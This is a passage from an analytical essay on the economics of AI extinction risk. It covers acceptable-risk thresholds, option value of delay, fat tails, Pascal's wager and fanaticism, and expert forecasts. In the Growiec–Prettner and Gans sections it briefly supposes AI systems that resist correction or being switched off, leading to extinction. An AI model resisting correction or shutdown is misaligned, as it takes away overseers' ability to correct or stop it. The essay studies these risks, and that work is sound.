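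Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with γ at 2) falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more. If the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. This is partly because Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive, and the population eventually doubles if the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. Someone who ignores the distant future, or who doubts that a larger population is better in itself, has no reason to accept a risk near 91%.

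### When refusing the technology is best

*The Economics of p(doom)* examines a similar question about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Growiec and Prettner assume that this AI takes over society's main decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to as much as 40% a year. In their central case, with growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and γ of 1.5, a planner acting for humanity should develop the technology only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That limit rises to 45% if γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if γ is 2.

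Growiec and Prettner also consider dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, the planner in the central case should develop it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. A system might also start with good goals but resist correction when they turn out to be mistaken. If this would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner should accept a 1.2% chance of it, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. With γ at 2, even the 0.003% is too much, and the planner should refuse to develop AI regardless of the later risk. The planner in the central case should also refuse if the annual danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption.

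These limits are much lower than Jones's because they assume a much higher value of life. At γ = 1.5, the published figures imply that a year of life today is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million at Jones's figure for consumption. No observed behavior supports a value anywhere near that. The value is so high because today's consumption is set at roughly 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living. Using Jones's value of 6 years of consumption, with everything else unchanged, would raise the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. At γ = 1, the implied value is only about 11 years of consumption, so the two papers give similar answers there.

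Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much consumption society would give up to make the technology safe if nobody could stop it. With γ at 1, it would give up 87.5% every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it seems, because an economy growing at 30% a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years. The estimate is also for removing the whole risk, which perhaps no available measure can do.

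Both papers rely on values of γ that economists have inferred from ordinary decisions about work, saving and investment. Many estimates are above 1, which favors caution. But nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption, and the size of the acceptable risk depends on assuming that the same utility curve holds that far. Growiec and Prettner call applying this kind of utility function to existential risk uncharted territory.

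### Waiting to learn

Society can delay using AI until it knows more about the risks. Suppose a technology is worth $10 billion if it is safe and loses $40 billion if it is not, and there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Adopting it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or $5 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of testing would reveal whether the technology is safe, at a cost of $1 billion in lost benefits. Society could then adopt it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or $8.1 billion. The extra $3.1 billion is an option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

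The case for waiting depends on the year's tests being informative and on an unsafe technology being costly to abandon. If the tests revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only $4.1 billion. If people could abandon an unsafe technology for a loss of $1 billion instead of $40 billion, adopting it now would be worth $8.9 billion.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. In a simple case where both technologies suit every sector equally well, a sector should adopt when

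Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output from the new technology today. On the right, μ is the current probability that the technology will ever prove disastrous, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the loss if the sector is stuck, which is the old output it can no longer produce plus the amount by which damage exceeds the new output from then on. Damage is d times output, g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the discount rate.

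Each year without a disaster lowers μ, the estimated probability that one is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, with an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming. By their formula, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors where the damage would be small should adopt the new technology first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows. In an example where the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

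If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is this slow even though the technology is better, because the damage grows along with its abilities. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 if it grows at 2.6%, and $500 if it grows at 3.8%. The result applies only when the damage from a disaster exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth favors faster adoption.

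Acemoglu and Lensman assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same, so their argument doesn't depend on curved utility. Their planner is cautious only because some mistakes are permanent. Companies that bear only part of the damage would adopt the technology too quickly.

The model fits misuse of AI better than extinction. It assumes that signs of trouble appear at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. But people learn little about what a dangerous system would do during years without one, and nobody learns from an extinction. Society also gives up little during the long delays in the example, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that society might learn more from early use, which could justify experiments in a few sectors.

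The economist Joshua Gans favors that approach. His Project Syndicate column, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. Gans (2024) also wants institutions to make AI adoption easier to reverse, which he describes as a form of insurance. In the $40 billion example, that change made it sensible to adopt immediately. Reversal would work for a faulty school tutoring program, but probably not for a system able to resist being switched off.

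### Deaths during the delay

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares AI development to a heart patient's choice between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

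Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for the rest of their lives, or about 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

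The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually some years, but fewer than ten. A long wait makes little sense if safety improves very quickly, because it isn't needed, or very slowly, because it achieves little. Under many assumptions, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, but he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

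The calculation counts only people who are already alive, and Bostrom stressed in introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that other factors matter too. It also relies entirely on expected years of life. By that measure, it would be justified to kill 97% of people to give the other 3% an extra 1,400 years each, which almost everyone would call monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

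### Growth that pays for protection

Slower growth may also leave humanity in danger for longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with risks that depend on the level of technology a society has reached, such as the risk of nuclear war once nuclear weapons exist. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the annual risk at that level and Ȧ the speed of progress, the cumulative risk is

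X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA.

Faster progress reduces risk by shortening the time spent at each stage. Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.2% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 9.5% if the stage lasts 50 years and 4.9% if it lasts 25. If the society stopped partway through, it would face that risk every year, and extinction would be certain in the long run.

Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. A poor society spends nothing on protection and lets the risk rise with technology. A rich one gains little from more consumption and has more to lose, so it spends heavily and the risk falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. The value of extra consumption then declines rapidly, which leads people to buy protection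 here and to refuse the gamble in Jones's model.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the annual risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. That increase is small, and it depends on the planner choosing the best policy and on society being able to use the gains from new technology to lower the risk without cutting present consumption. The leap advances every technology at once, so the result is not an argument against slowing one dangerous technology while others continue.

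AI may pose a different kind of danger, which comes from creating new systems rather than from living with existing ones. If each new system carries a fixed risk, as in Jones's models, building the same systems sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never building the most dangerous ones lowers it. If doubling the speed of development more than doubles the annual risk, perhaps because developers have less time for testing, slowing down makes people safer unless extra protection offsets the added risk. A danger that arrives within a few years would also come before decades of growth could pay for protection.

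In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and could easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a weak one against delaying a particular AI system.

### How much safety a year of delay must buy

Suppose a successful AI would end some other danger that kills with probability h each year, and would make life afterward so long that the years before it hardly matter. If P is the chance that launching the AI kills everyone, another year of waiting is worthwhile when

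fall in P over the year > h × (1 − P).

For people alive today, h is their own chance of dying. The 170,000 daily deaths come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If P is 10%, a year's delay must lower it by about 0.7 percentage points. A constant death rate matching Bostrom's 40-year life expectancy would be 2.5% a year, so the delay would have to lower P by more than 2 points. That rate overstates the harm of a short wait, because most people now alive will die decades from now.

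For someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, h is the chance of extinction from other causes. If h is 0.1% a year, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure for the total risk today, the delay needs to lower P by only 0.09 points to be worthwhile. If safety research lowers P by 0.3 points a year, this person should wait, but someone who counts only the present generation should not.

Jones's model gives less extreme answers because it discounts the future and values the years before AI. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate. A 10% risk is well below the 29% limit, so using AI immediately is better than never using it. But waiting ten years would be better still if the risk then fell to 5%. If AI didn't lengthen lives, people would have less to lose by waiting, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 4% risk to 2.9%. Jones's limits therefore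 don't determine when to use AI, and Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model and, after correcting a coding error in 2025, found cases in which a pause was best.

Decision-makers may weigh these losses differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the leaders of governments and AI companies are unusually willing to take existential risks, and that competition pushes them further. If one company waits while its rivals continue, the world may also lose some of the benefits of that company's work without becoming any safer.

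## When tiny probabilities dominate the calculation

Most of the risks in the preceding calculations were between 0.1% and 50%. The same arithmetic applies to a risk of one in a trillion, and if the loss is large enough, the expected loss can outweigh everything else people care about. Economists ran into this problem when they studied the worst outcomes of climate change. Philosophers have argued about it since the 17th century, when Blaise Pascal proposed a wager on the existence of God. Some critics call the insurance argument another Pascal's wager, which accurately describes arguments that multiply a minuscule probability by an astronomical number of future lives, but not the case for reducing a 1% risk to people now alive.

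### When an expected loss becomes infinite

Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, and that a disaster ten times as large is always a tenth as likely. Each size of disaster then adds 100 expected deaths a year. If disasters could be of any size, the total would be infinite, and the least likely ones would account for nearly all of it. If a disaster ten times as large were instead a twentieth as likely, successive sizes would add 100, 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200 expected deaths a year.

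Both examples follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss X exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α), for x of 1 or more.

The expected loss is α / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. The first example, where α is 1, therefore has an infinite expected loss, while the second, where α is about 1.3, has a finite one. But no disaster can kill more than about 8 billion people, so the first example really has only six sizes of disaster, which together add up to 600 expected deaths a year.

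Power laws have fat tails. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), an outcome more than three standard deviations above the average has a 0.13% chance. Under a power law with an α of 3, the chance is 1.5%, according to Conte and Kelly's *Understanding the Improbable* (2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics. The worst loss so far is also a poor guide to the size of the next record. When α is 1.3, a loss that breaks the record will on average be more than four times as large as the old one.

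### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Fat tails can arise just because people do not know how variable the world is. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it falls more than 6 units below its mean is about one in a billion. But if there is a 1% chance that the standard deviation is really 3, the chance of such a fall rises to about 1 in 4,400, and nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is 3.

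Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, generalized this. In his model, people estimate the standard deviation, which can take any value, from a limited number of observations. Their forecast then follows a Student-t distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve but has tails that shrink as a power law. More observations thin the tails but don't remove the problem, because extreme events are too rare for anyone to determine their frequency from a finite sample.

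The theorem combines this forecast with the value of consumption to people who have very little. Let y be the logarithm of future consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. The amount of consumption someone would give up today for one more certain unit in the future is

E(M) = β ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy.

Here β discounts the future, γ is relative risk aversion and f(y) is the probability density of y. The term e^(−γy) is the value of an extra unit, which rises exponentially as y falls. If y follows a normal distribution and people know its standard deviation, f(y) shrinks faster than e^(−γy) rises, so the integral is finite. With the Student-t distribution, f(y) shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite. This holds for any discount rate and any constant, positive γ. Taken literally, the result means society should give up almost everything today to make the future slightly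 safer.

Weitzman did not take the infinity literally. He added a floor D, the level of consumption below which people die, and linked it to λ, the value of life in years of consumption. When γ is 2, the floor is

D = 1 / (1 + λ).

Studies of ordinary risks imply a λ of roughly 100, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thought a λ of 1,000 might better suit the survival of civilization, and that value lowers the floor to about 0.1%. His dismal theorem states that E(M) grows without limit as λ grows, no matter how much data people have.

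The same utility function gives the share of consumption that people would pay to remove a probability q of a catastrophe that ends all life:

willingness to pay = qλ / (1 + qλ).

In Weitzman's example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, and people would pay 83% of their consumption. If λ is 100, they would pay 33%. The answer depends heavily on λ, which nobody knows how to measure when the loss is a whole civilization.

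### An asteroid at any price

The theorem depends on the assumption that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero, and the climate economist William Nordhaus objected to it. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines that society could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion. Under this assumption, society should pay even if the chance of a collision is 10^(−20) or 10^(−1,000,000). Nordhaus considers this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

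Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail is not enough to produce the infinity. Suppose that the probability density of consumption c is proportional to c^k near zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if

γ < k + 1.

Output losses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 suggest a k of about 3, so γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. These data are reasonable evidence about wars and slumps but weak evidence about AI, because every country in them survived and could trade with others that were doing better.

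Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, the risk of them should not affect what society does. This point applies to AI with more force, and it resembles Parson's complaint about Posner's method.

*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) keeps the fat tail but limits the value of an extra unit of consumption. It assumes that warming of T degrees Celsius divides consumption by 1 + T, so when γ is 2, an extra unit is worth (1 + T)² times as much as today. The paper compares a thin-tailed forecast of warming with a fat-tailed one that follows a power law. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5 degrees, but the chance of more than 20 degrees is 0.0045% with the thin tail and 1.7% with the fat one. Without the limit, the expected value of an extra unit is 13 with the thin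 tail and infinite with the fat one.

If the value stops rising at some level of consumption, both answers are finite. Pindyck's equations give the following results.

| Consumption at which the value of an extra unit stops rising | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1/7 of today's | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 1/16 of today's | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 1/100 of today's | 13.0 | 62.6 |
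| 1/1,000 of today's | 13.0 | 298.0 |

In the first row, the thin tail makes the stronger case for action because it assigns more probability to moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that whether a tail is fat or thin does not by itself determine how much to spend.

The last two rows illustrate a point from *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman's (2009) reply to an earlier version of Nordhaus's paper. He argued that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail, but that the answer then depends on where they cut it. The fat-tailed answer rises almost fivefold when the lower limit on consumption moves from a hundredth of today's level to a thousandth, and no evidence favors one limit over the other. Conte and Kelly report a similar result from Newbold and Daigneault. If consumption cannot fall below 0.5% of its current level, people should pay 10% of their consumption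 each year to prevent all warming, but if it can fall to a ten-millionth, they should pay 99%.

Weitzman also compared the dispute to advice about fire insurance. If one expert tells a homeowner that full cover is unnecessary and an equally credible expert says it is essential, the homeowner should not toss a coin, because lacking essential cover costs much more than buying unnecessary cover. That is right, but the homeowner also needs to know the premium. Pindyck points out that society faces many possible catastrophes at once. If there are twelve, and people would pay 10% of GDP to avoid each one if it were the only threat, they cannot pay 120% to avoid them all.

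### What is left of the theorem for AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes besides climate change, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" as an exotic one. But Weitzman's dismal theorem does not apply to AI extinction risk as Jones models it. Jones counts only people now alive and values each life at about 180 years of consumption, so the loss cannot exceed the total value of those lives.

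With λ at 180, Weitzman's formula gives the share of one year's consumption that a person would pay to remove a risk of extinction.

| Risk of extinction | Share of a year's consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.018% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000018% |

Removing a one-in-a-million risk is worth about $10 to an American who consumes $56,000 a year. Removing a very small risk is therefore worth very little, so no remote scenario can dominate the calculation.

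Uncertainty about the probability still matters. Suppose the true risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%. Expected utility depends only on the average, which is just over 5%, and nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. Someone with these beliefs should therefore act on a risk about half as large as the higher estimate and 500 times as large as the lower one. This effect is much milder than that of the dismal theorem, because the average can never exceed the highest estimate that anyone takes seriously.

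The theorem becomes relevant again when the loss has no clear upper limit, as when someone counts all future generations or fears outcomes worse than death. A very low floor on consumption has a similar effect. Growiec and Prettner set the floor so low that, by Weitzman's method, a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption when γ is 2. Their planner would then refuse even a 0.003% risk, but this result depends more on the choice of floor than on anything about AI.

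Climate policy has one more protection that AI policy may lack. Conte and Kelly describe models in which people watch the temperature, learn within a few decades whether they are in the tail, and change course. An AI catastrophe that unfolded in weeks would not leave time for this.

### Pascal's wager and the devil's tickets

Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up for it. A modern variation, Pascal's mugging, replaces the infinite reward with a very large one. A stranger asks Pascal for 10 livres and promises 10 quadrillion units of happiness in return. Pascal is almost sure that the stranger is lying. But if a livre is worth one unit, paying has a higher expected value than refusing whenever the probability that the stranger is honest is above one in a quadrillion. If Pascal still hesitates, the stranger can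 promise more.

The usual answer to both Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging is that opposite possibilities cancel out. A god might reward honest doubt instead of belief, and another stranger might secretly reward people who refuse to pay the mugger. Nobody has better evidence for the original claims than for these opposites. This is a good reason not to give the mugger 10 livres, but it doesn't help when the probabilities are clear and still very small.

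Beckstead and Thomas (2023) give an example in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the reward by 10 and lowers its probability by only 0.1%.

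| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each exchange seems clearly worth making, yet someone who makes all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

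- A reckless theory approves of the whole chain. For any certain good and any probability above zero, some reward is large enough to make the gamble better. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A timid theory rejects at least one exchange. At some point, no increase in the reward, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory approves of each exchange but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

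Most philosophers are reluctant to give up that principle, because someone who prefers each ticket to the one before, and the first to the last, would pay for a series of trades that ends with the ticket they started with. The main dispute is therefore between recklessness and timidity.

Both attitudes have appeared in the debate over AI. With γ at 2, the planner in Jones's second model is timid about wealth, because utility can never rise above 7 and so even infinite consumption could not justify a risk above 7.1%. Bostrom's calculation in expected years of life has no such limit. If a successful superintelligence gave people a million years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone would rise from about 97% to 99.996%. Reckless reasoning can therefore support launching a dangerous AI as easily as it can support caution.

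### The case for fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022, largely by showing what people must accept if they reject it. One argument uses the chain of tickets, where it is hard to say which exchange a sensible person should refuse. Someone who refuses because there is an upper limit on how good things can be will also have to judge gambles with ordinary odds by that limit. Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which 10^10 years of happy life come close to the limit. Two gambles each depend on the toss of a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 years of happiness or an hour of misery, and the second gives 10^80 years of happiness or an hour and one second of misery. The timid person must choose the first, giving up an even chance of 10^70 times as much happiness to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

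Timidity also makes people's choices depend on events they cannot affect. If the total value of happy lives has an upper limit, how much good someone does by saving a life depends on how many happy people live in distant galaxies, since the universe may already be close to that limit. In a related example from Wilkinson, someone who rejects fanaticism may prefer a long shot while unsure how well people lived in ancient India, even though they know they would prefer the safe option whatever historians found.

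The main problem for fanaticism is that the principles behind these arguments contradict it. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, starts with a lottery, W, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. W creates 2 happy lives if this takes one flip, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. X and Y have the same odds but create one fewer life in each outcome, so each is worse than W. If distant lives make no difference to what is best here, then two copies of W, one here and one in another galaxy, must be better than X here and Y there.

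Now let X and Y share an extra coin. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y still have the right odds, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of W. The pair therefore cannot be worse than the two copies, so the principle about distant lives must be false in its general form. Russell finds a similar contradiction in the principle behind Wilkinson's example about India. Narrower versions of both principles avoid the contradictions and still support fanaticism, so Russell leaves the question open.

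Lotteries like W pose another problem for fanatics. W's expected number of lives is infinite, so a fanatic prefers it to any result it could produce. However many lives it created, they would wish they could exchange them for another try. And since fanatics prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward to any certain good, they must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

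### The case for ignoring very small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. He called this Nicolausian discounting after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. It appeals because it lets people turn down the mugger and the devil without limiting the value of lives. They can keep using expected value for ordinary decisions and still refuse to trade a guaranteed good for a one-in-10^21 chance of a greater one. Most people find that refusal intuitive, however large the promised reward.

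Ignoring small probabilities is a problem because the size of a probability depends on how people describe the outcomes. Someone might have a one-half chance of living ten more happy years, but any exact way of spending those years has a minuscule probability. If they ignored every small probability, they could end up ignoring the whole ten years. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the distribution, whose combined probability is below a threshold. But the threshold then matters far too much, because someone following this rule would always prefer saving one life with a probability just above the threshold to saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities differ by a trillionth of a percent.

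Repeated risks cause a similar problem. Gregory Lewis, who works on reducing existential risk, estimates in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that a British pedestrian who crosses a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of injury. A person who ignored any risk below 1 in 100,000 would never look. On Lewis's figure, crossing one road a day for 80 years would give them about a 20% chance of at least one injury.

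A rule of ignoring small probabilities does not settle the decisions for which people most want it. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real choices usually involve small changes to a moderate probability. A candidate may have about a 50% chance of winning with or without one person's vote. Similarly, a donation to AI safety might lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%. Both figures are far above any plausible threshold for ignoring a probability, so the rule gives no reason to ignore the difference.

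One could extend the rule to ignore tiny changes in probability as well, but Tarsney proves that a fully general ban on fanatical choices then conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences should not form a cycle, that people should prefer options that are better in a basic sense, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should instead allow for gaps in their preferences, so that neither the long shot nor the safe option is rationally required. This is less satisfying than a rule, but it avoids defending an arbitrary threshold.

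### Is AI risk a Pascal's wager?

Some arguments about AI resemble Pascal's. Tarsney quotes an earlier calculation by Bostrom, who estimated that a future civilization could support at least 10^52 lives in digital form. Bostrom gave this estimate a 1% chance of being right and considered lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^30 expected lives, though Bostrom reported a lower figure of 10^20. Anyone who acts on that calculation would give up almost any certain benefit for a change in risk too small to notice.

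The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have also invoked Pascal's wager when criticizing arguments from AI extinction risk. But people who worry about AI rarely put the risk anywhere near 10^(−20). *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, reports that people working on AI safety gave figures such as 10%, 20% and 50% for human extinction within ten years. The blogger's own guess is about 1%, which is roughly the share of Americans in prison. People reason about such probabilities all the time. The figures may be wrong because the evidence is bad, but acting on them doesn't require a strange theory of decision.

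Lewis suggests a much lower threshold. He thinks people should stop worrying about Pascal's mugging whenever a probability is at least one in a million, because ordinary prudence already covers risks of that size. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and crashes caused by engine failure kill people on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still use aircraft that can fly on one engine, train pilots in simulators for engine failures after takeoff, and expect them to plan for one before each flight. Skipping this planning once would almost certainly make no difference, but people regard the planning as sensible, not as a case of Pascal's mugging.

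The airline example is weaker than it looks because extinction can happen only once, while airlines operate millions of flights a year. Their precautions are therefore almost certain to save someone eventually, and accident records show which ones work.

Asteroid defense is a closer match. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, which is at or below his own threshold. He thinks most people are glad that astronomers look for these asteroids, so either the threshold is too strict or those people are making a mistake. Lewis calls the threshold very conservative. He accepts that some precautions may cost too much for their expected benefit, but thinks people should reject them for that reason rather than rule them out in advance as Pascalian.

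Readers of Lewis's post replied that the real problem was unreliable estimates, not small probabilities. One argued that a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction could be a good reason to act if it came from a reliable model of asteroid orbits, while a much larger probability would deserve suspicion if someone had more or less made it up. Another, considering a year of work on AI safety, described multiplying five rough guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five were off by that much in the same direction, the answer would be off by a factor of 100,000.

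This reply improves on a simple threshold and explains why the mugger's offer deserves so little weight. A larger promise is not better evidence, and Pascal can reasonably trust the stranger less as the promise grows. People who compare many speculative projects should also expect the most impressive one to disappoint, since they probably chose it partly because of errors in its favor. Lewis, in what appears to be his response in the same discussion, accepts all this but recommends including these reasons for doubt in the probability estimate. Someone who finds AI catastrophe outlandish might cut the experts' probability by a factor of 100, or even 1,000, but should then use the result without discounting it further. Cutting 10% by a factor of 1,000 leaves 1 in 10,000, which is still a hundred times Lewis's threshold.

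Poor evidence is a bigger problem when it leaves people unsure whether an action helps or harms. Another reader proposed ignoring any argument that supports the opposite action equally well. AI safety research might fail this test if it were as likely to speed up the development of dangerous systems as to make them safer. Even if the chance of extinction were 50%, a measure equally likely to raise or lower it by the same amount would have no expected benefit.

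### One person's share

A reader of the Thing of Things post who works in AI safety said the best version of the Pascalian charge is that the danger may be real and large, but a typical person can hardly change it. This objection applies much less to governments. By Shulman and Thornley's figures, $10 billion of AI safety spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, about 15 times Lewis's threshold.

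Suppose 10,000 researchers together lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Each researcher's average share is 1 in 10 million, which is below the threshold of one in a million. Lewis allows for this by asking whether the probability reaches the threshold on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the work. The joint effort does, at 1 in 1,000. Without this allowance, each researcher could dismiss their own contribution as Pascalian, and nobody would do work that everyone agreed was worth doing.

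The researcher's case also doesn't depend on astronomical numbers. With 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 1 in 10 million saves 800 lives on average, far more than most careers do. If the researcher reduced it by only one in a trillion, the work would save 0.008 lives on average and would be hard to justify without counting future generations. The decision depends on whether to accept fanaticism only when the reduction is that small.

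## Where the probability estimates come from and how reliable they are

Jones's 1% risk of extinction was an assumption, and so were most of the other probabilities in the calculations so far. Nobody can count past AI catastrophes the way insurers count fires, so researchers usually estimate the risk by asking people for their judgment. The median answer in one survey of college graduates was 1 in 30 million, while a researcher at OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70%. The estimates are good evidence that many people who know the field take the danger seriously, but they are too unreliable for a government to use in judging whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

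### Experts and superforecasters

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over short periods. They made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%.

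The median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that people within each group also disagreed. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave no more than 0.25%.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why people disagreed so much. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median sceptic gave 0.10%, a 250-fold difference. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.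 The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap does not measure how far experts in general differ, but its persistence suggests that more argument will not close it.

Much of the 250-fold difference between the two groups was about timing. Both could summarize the other's case well, and both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the median estimates were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

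### Surveys of researchers and the public

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, writing to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues and receiving 2,778 replies. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", though one version of the question produced a median of 10%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 16%. In the published version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

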